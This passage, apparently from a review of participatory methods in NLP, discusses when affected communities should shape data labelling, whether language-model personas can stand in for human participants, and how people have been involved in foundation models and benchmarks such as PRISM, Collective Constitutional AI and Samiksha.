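Fluent speakers can label data for some tasks without consulting a community group, such as marking nouns and verbs or detecting whether a review is favourable. A participant in Cunningham and colleagues' focus group gave the example "I hate how this show ended on a cliffhanger". A crude program would label the sentence negative because it contains the word "hate", but a fluent speaker may understand that the viewer can't wait for the next episode. Workshops about such labels would also take up hours that an overstretched charity needs for other work.

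Asking people what they want is also hard. Mukhija and colleagues, who favour involving users, explain that people may lack the information to choose between technologies, or may be unable to imagine ones that don't exist yet. People asked how much they would pay for a feature may ignore the limits of their income, and some people say yes too readily to yes-or-no questions. Respondents can instead choose between complete products, such as a $100 spell checker in their own language and a $30 voice search in English. But researchers can't tell from one choice whether the price, the language or the use of voice decided it, so they have to present many combinations.

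Speakers may also want something that researchers don't expect. Mukhija and colleagues note that someone who speaks a minority language may prefer technology in the majority language because that language offers better economic opportunities. They say it would be futile and overbearing to press the minority-language version on such a person. This is a reason not to assume that every community wants a dataset, and to ask before building one.

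The sceptical argument is strongest for a well-documented standard language, when labels describe grammar or plain meaning, competent speakers mostly agree, and mistakes are easy to notice and do little harm. It is weaker when speakers of different varieties would disagree. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Sap and colleagues that Perspective, a tool that scores text for toxicity, gave disproportionately high scores to tweets with features of African American English. An English speaker who doesn't know that variety may make the same mistake. A team could reduce the problem by hiring annotators who speak the variety, even without giving them any say in the design.

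Hiring the right annotators is not enough when the categories are in dispute. If the guidelines have no label for pity, even a skilled disabled annotator can't record it. Hiring the right annotators also doesn't settle whether to collect recordings at all or who may use them, since a native speaker can transcribe an elder's story perfectly without having the right to publish it.

Low participation isn't a failing for tasks like tagging nouns, and a single participation rate for all of NLP would be misleading. But this doesn't excuse the low rates in counterspeech and education, where targets of abuse, teachers and learners are easy to identify and have an obvious stake in the result.

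### Remedies and what has become of them

Researchers have proposed several remedies, each of which addresses only some of the causes.

| Remedy | Obstacle it addresses | What people have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Money for contact before the plan is final | Fixed plans, lack of contacts | A small grant for the Gaelic pilot |
| Review criteria that reward participation | The emphasis on scores and speed | Reports of annotators' demographics, but not of their influence |
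| Publishing participants' feedback | Inexperience with methods | Anonymous feedback in the career chatbot project |
| Standing community boards | Lack of contacts, managers' targets | Boards at companies and universities |
| Courses on the social side of computing | Missing skills | University courses, including one at Duke |
| Shared infrastructure for participation | The demands of scale | Case studies by Young and colleagues |

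Wilson and colleagues advise researchers to talk to affected people, even informally, before finalising their aims, and to budget for delays. In the Gaelic pilot, a small grant helped the team find its first contacts and learn how to work with them, but the pilot doesn't show whether such grants lead to more participation later. A funder could test this by offering a few months of early funding to some applicants, chosen by lottery, and counting how often communities changed or rejected the original plan.

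Changing what reviewers look for could be a relatively inexpensive way to encourage participatory research. Dinkar and colleagues note that researchers who submit to ACL venues now normally describe their annotators' age, education and gender. Reviewers could also ask what participants changed and whether they could have stopped the project. Researchers might exaggerate how much influence a token consultation had, so their answers would be more reliable if participants could confirm them.

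Wilson and colleagues also want researchers to collect and publish what participants thought of taking part. In the career chatbot project, staff said anonymously that the study had helped them in their work, and only three of the 23 panel members dropped out. Reports like this could help other teams choose a method that doesn't waste people's time, but they would not help a team that has no money or that uses someone else's old data.

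Advisory boards can provide lasting contacts if the right people sit on them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Google, Meta and Microsoft have set up boards of outside experts, but these boards rarely include any from the language communities that the technology has harmed most. Cunningham and colleagues consider the University of Washington's Black Community Research Council a better model and think universities face fewer barriers than companies. The academics Delgado and colleagues interviewed would probably disagree, given what they said about tenure and short projects.

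None of these remedies deals directly with the reuse of old datasets. Reviewers could ask researchers who reuse a dataset about abuse to have members of the targeted group check a random sample of it. With 200 posts, the researchers could estimate, to within about seven percentage points, how often the group rejects the old labels. This would not give anyone a say in how the dataset was built, but it would take a few days instead of two years, and the next team would know whether the old labels are still worth using.

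## Can language models stand in for participants, and can participation scale?

Even a quick check of old labels requires members of the targeted group who have time to read abuse. Some researchers have proposed using a large language model instead.

A model can take a person's place in two ways. As an annotator, it receives the guidelines and a post, and returns a label. As a simulated participant, it also receives a persona, a description of the person it should imitate. For the abuse dataset, a prompt might describe a 34-year-old deaf woman from Leeds and ask whether she would find a post abusive. The team could repeat this with 1,000 descriptions and treat the answers as survey responses. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) mentions a company that advertises user research "without the users".

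### Speed, cost and protection from abuse

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 16 proposals (13 papers and three commercial products) to replace human participants with models. Ten were in favour, five were mixed and one was critical. Speed was a reason in 14 of the 16, lower cost in eight, a wider range of people in eight, and protecting participants from harm in six. One paper estimated that labels from a model cost about a thirtieth of what crowdworkers charge. The reviewers looked only at sources that tested or sold the idea, so the ten in favour don't show what most researchers think.

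Protecting annotators is a serious argument for using language models in their place when a dataset contains abuse. If 1,000 of the 10,000 posts are abusive and five people label each one, they will read abuse 5,000 times in total. If the annotators belong to the targeted group, much of it will be about them. Agnew and colleagues accept that the technical faults of today's models do not weaken this argument.

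The argument about range is weaker, because simulated disabled people add something only if the model imitates disabled people well.

### Do personas resemble the people they imitate?

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, give two reasons to doubt that language models can stand in for participants. First, web text rarely includes information about who wrote it, and much of the text that mentions blind people comes from sighted authors. A model asked to answer as a blind person may therefore repeat what sighted people imagine. Second, training rewards a model for predicting the most probable text, which favours the most common answer over the full range of answers.

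To test this, they recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, some people answered questions as members of the group, and outsiders answered as they thought a member would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, gave 100 answers per question for each identity. The researchers used six measures, such as the number of shared words, to see whether the models' answers were more like the members' or the outsiders'.

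One question asked what it is like to have the identity in American society today, and two asked for political opinions. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity for the first question and 48 for the other two. The table shows in how many of these the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations.

| Persona | Life with the identity (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
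|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

All six measures use the same answers, so 18 out of 24 comparisons is weaker evidence than 18 separate experiments would be. But the problem is clear in individual answers. GPT-4's answer about immigration, written as someone with impaired vision, mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border. A sighted person might well assume that blindness affects every opinion a blind person holds.

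The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure, which Wang and colleagues call flattening. On a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three points. People placed their own answers on the scale, but GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers, which may explain some of the gap. However, the models' answers also varied less in wording, which was compared without using the scale. For instance, the simulated non-binary people often complained that others ignored their pronouns, while real participants pointed out that non-binary people don't all use the same ones.

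Two remedies helped a little. Giving the persona a typical name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man" often brought answers closer to those of Black participants. Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model pick less probable words more often, increased variety, but GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

The results were much less worrying for annotation. When the task was to judge whether messages were toxic or to rephrase a text positively, the personas' answers were no closer to outsiders' imitations of a group than to the group's own answers, partly because identity made little difference to the answers. Wang and colleagues think models may be acceptable annotators for datasets that would cost too much to label by hand. However, the toxicity task used only three messages and compared only races, so it didn't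 test whether a simulated deaf woman would recognise an insult about sign language.

### Tests of newer models

Wang and colleagues predicted that these problems would last as long as developers trained models in the same way. Test results published in 2026 mostly support this prediction, at least for opinion surveys.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared two Claude and two Llama models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people of the same age, sex, education and so on. On questions about American attitudes, no model beat the table. On questions about values in 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. The comparison favours the table because it was built from other people's answers to the same questions, and a team without such survey data could not build it.

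Chen and colleagues also found that group membership explained far more of the variation in the models' answers than in people's. Politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. The larger models were no better in this respect than the smallest.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found the same tendency in an October 2026 test of GPT-6.1 Sol. The personas' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and care for veterans, were 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Party explained 7.6 times as much of the variation among the personas as among real people. The two smaller models in the study did better on both measures. GPT-6.1 Sol answered all of each persona's questions at once and on a low reasoning setting,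 which may have made its answers more uniform.

The usual remedies, such as asking for diverse answers or adding a life story, mainly made the personas erratic. Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona lasting opinions that differed from its party's line. This worked well for the smaller models but only partly for GPT-6.1 Sol. The method also needs published results from real surveys to correct the answers.

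The way a team describes its personas can even reverse the error. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested four open models and measured how much answers differed between countries, as a percentage of the real difference. Personas that stated only a country exaggerated the differences, to between 184% and 501%. Detailed profiles shrank them to between 14% and 59%, although these profiles usually scored best on standard measures of accuracy. The profiles were not adapted to each country, which may explain some of the shrinkage. A team couldn't tell which error it was making without asking real people.

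Simulating more people doesn't help. Suppose 60% of disabled users find pitying posts abusive, but a model's personas say so 80% of the time. With 1,000 personas, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.025

The team would confidently report a wrong answer of 80%, give or take 2.5 points. A random sample of 50 real users would have a margin of about 14 points, but its estimate would be right on average.

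Models did not label abuse in any of these tests, and questions about party politics may elicit more stereotypes than most questions do. A future model could be much more accurate, so the inaccuracy of current models is a weak reason to reject simulated participants permanently.

### What an accurate simulation would leave out

If a model could predict exactly how each member of a disabled people's association would vote on the draft labels, the instrumental argument would give the team little reason to hold a meeting. The argument that people are owed a say would be unaffected, just as a perfect election forecast wouldn't entitle the forecaster to appoint the winner.

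Agnew and colleagues make a similar distinction. They list practical faults of models, such as invented facts, outdated attitudes and missing minority views, and accept that technical progress may remove them. Their deeper objection is about power. Replacing a participant with a persona gives developers more control, because a participant can withhold her data, leave, complain, or tell a journalist that the project is unethical, and a persona can do none of this on her behalf. A persona also answers only the questions the team thought to ask.

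They also argue that researchers lose understanding when models replace participants. In their example, an alien wanders into a laboratory and happens to press "two" on a seven-point scale of preference for a website. The researcher can record the number, but she can't put herself in the alien's position, so she has no reason to think the alien was expressing a preference. This objection is stronger for psychology than for annotation, because a label can be useful whatever produced it, as long as the people it concerns can check and overrule it.

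Simulation looks more attractive when the alternative is to ask nobody. A team with no money could use a model to find confusing questions before taking up a charity's time. Wang and colleagues are more tolerant of such uses, but they found that brainstorming doesn't require simulated identities. Random personas, with details such as a pet cat and a favourite meal, usually produced a wider range of ideas than personas defined by race or disability. Johnson and colleagues suggest that communities could save time by revising scoring criteria drafted by a model, but people might only tidy up the draft instead of asking for something different.

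A community can also choose to hand over work to a model. Agnew and colleagues say that an inclusive process would ask people whether they want to give up their role. The association might write the guidelines, label 500 posts, and let a model label the other 9,500. Its members would avoid reading most of the abuse, and they would still have a say if the association could inspect the results and stop the project.

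### When the affected people number over a billion

The association at least knows who its members are. A general-purpose chatbot can have more than a billion users, and it also affects people whose doctors, teachers or employers use it. Ziems and colleagues admit that listing everyone indirectly affected can seem impossible, and advise developers to start with those most likely to be harmed or least likely to be represented.

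In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) examined how developers involve the public in foundation models, which are large models that can be adapted to many purposes. In the most common method, crowdworkers compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a second model that scores the chatbot's answers during further training. Suresh and colleagues classify this as "consult" because the workers only choose between answers. They place "red teaming", in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave, somewhere between "consult" and "include". The experts may discuss their findings with the developers, but the developers still decide what to change.

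They call this limit the participatory ceiling and think it has two causes. Companies control the models and have little incentive to share that control. The models are also meant to work everywhere, whereas people know most about their own circumstances. A teacher can judge the risks of a tutoring program in her classroom, but her experience helps her much less if a company asks whether it is more important for a model to be respectful or to make its intentions clear.

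### Taking decisions one field at a time

Suresh and colleagues propose moving most participation away from the foundation model. They add a layer called the "subfloor", where people in one field, such as health care or journalism, share datasets, tests, adapted models and rules. In the "surface" layer above it, a particular hospital or newspaper decides whether and how to use a model.

One of their hypothetical cases is a program that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients. Patient groups from several communities would pool recordings of their dialects and name the medical risks that worry them. The groups could then adapt one speech model for all these communities and test it for those risks. Each clinic would discuss the program with its own patients and staff, who could reject it.

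The shared layer could save a lot of work. If eight communities each had to negotiate with 200 clinics, there would be 1,600 negotiations, compared with 208 if each community and clinic dealt once with a common organisation. The saving depends on the clinics' needs being similar enough that they can use the same recordings and tests.

Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that a subfloor for the whole English language would be almost as centralised as the foundation model, and that when something goes wrong, the developer, the common organisation and the clinic can each blame the others. They add that participants would still have to give up their time, and that an adapted model keeps many of the underlying model's faults.

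Several of the same researchers explored the idea with journalists. Tseng, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership, Not Just Happy Talk*, interviewed 20 people, including reporters, data journalists and editors, about what a model led by journalists might look like. The project produced a plan for such a model and for an organisation to run it, but did not train a model. Fordham University's profile of one of the researchers, *Aimee Rinehart*, calls the organisation the Newsroom Tooling Alliance.

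Some newsrooms have more reason to join an alliance than others. Tech Policy Press' *Could an Alliance of News Organizations Build an LLM for Journalism* quotes someone who resented that *The New York Times* could strike a deal with OpenAI while he had "no bargaining power". An alliance would give small publishers like him more influence, but a large newspaper may earn more by negotiating alone. In April 2026, four of the five researchers organised a workshop on the collective governance of AI in newsrooms (Brown University, 2026). The research so far shows what journalists want from a shared model, but not whether competing companies would pay for one.

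### What could contributors to large collections decide?

Other projects have tried to involve many people directly, and the number of contributors says little about their influence.

*Kaleidoscope*, by Salazar, Fernández Burda and colleagues (2025), contains 20,911 multiple-choice exam questions in 18 languages, more than half of which require the model to interpret an image. Organisers led by the research group of the company Cohere put out an open call, and most who responded were independent researchers in the group's online community. They found existing exams in their own languages and checked the licences. They had to follow a fixed format and guidelines on which exams to collect, whereas Masakhane's members could start a benchmark of their own. The questions reflect what teachers and governments consider worth testing. Nobody asked Nepali speakers, whose language accounts for only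 126 of the questions, what they need a model to know.

PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, records what people prefer in a chatbot. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, had 8,011 conversations with 21 models. They chose what to talk about, rated the answers and explained what they liked. The dataset keeps each person's ratings alongside their background, so later researchers can see disagreements that a majority vote would hide, but those researchers, not the participants, decide whose preferences a model should follow.

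Anthropic went further in 2023 with Collective Constitutional AI, by using the public's answers to train a model. As Suresh and colleagues describe it, a representative sample of about 1,000 American adults voted on principles for a chatbot and could propose their own. Anthropic trained the model to follow the principles with high agreement. It dropped contested ones, such as those on whether to put the individual or the common good first, although a vote matters most on such questions. A sample of 1,000 would also include only about ten people who stutter. They could propose a principle about being patient with pauses, but it would need support from hundreds of others.

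The first version of Samiksha, the Indian test of chatbots, was much smaller and gave some participants more influence. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, consulted five health organisations, each of which chose its own representative. Fifteen paid workers wrote questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and translated others that people had asked the organisations' chatbots.

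| Collection | Who contributed | What they decided | What others decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaleidoscope | Mostly independent researchers | Which exams to submit | Format, guidelines, scoring |
| PRISM | 1,500 people in 75 countries | Topics of conversation, ratings | How developers use the ratings |
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 American adults | Votes on principles, new proposals | Which level of agreement was enough, how to train the model |
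| Samiksha (first version) | Five organisations and a group of paid workers | Many of the topics and criteria, the questions, which answers were better | The field of health, the models, the overall method |

The organisations in Samiksha were unpaid and had time for a few hours of interviews, but not for writing questions or scoring answers. The fifteen workers earned ten rupees per question. Fourteen had been to university and all used chatbots regularly, so they were probably not typical of the low-income and rural people the organisations serve.

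Samiksha also tested whether models could replace the people who scored the answers. Twenty-three native speakers, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M all rated answers from three models. The two judge models' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with people's scores. People rated the Chinese model Qwen3 highest, while GPT-4o rated Sarvam-M highest. Both judge models are now outdated. The native speakers were not doctors, so they may have misjudged medical accuracy, but they were much better placed to judge whether an answer was clear and useful to them.

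The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* reports that people contributed over 100,000 ratings for the later, larger version. In one example, a woman asks in a mixture of Hindi and English how to stay safe from a violent husband without sending him to jail. A chatbot replies in English with a section of the law. A reply informed by a helpline counsellor offers her a confidential number to call, where someone will speak her language. The first answer is legally correct, so a test that checked only facts would probably pass it.

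*MonitrLLM* (2026) would let a community run such tests itself. It provides a browser extension and software the community can host on its own server, so members can judge a model on their own tasks and definition of success. If the model fails, they can publish the results or stop using it, but the developer still decides whether to fix it.
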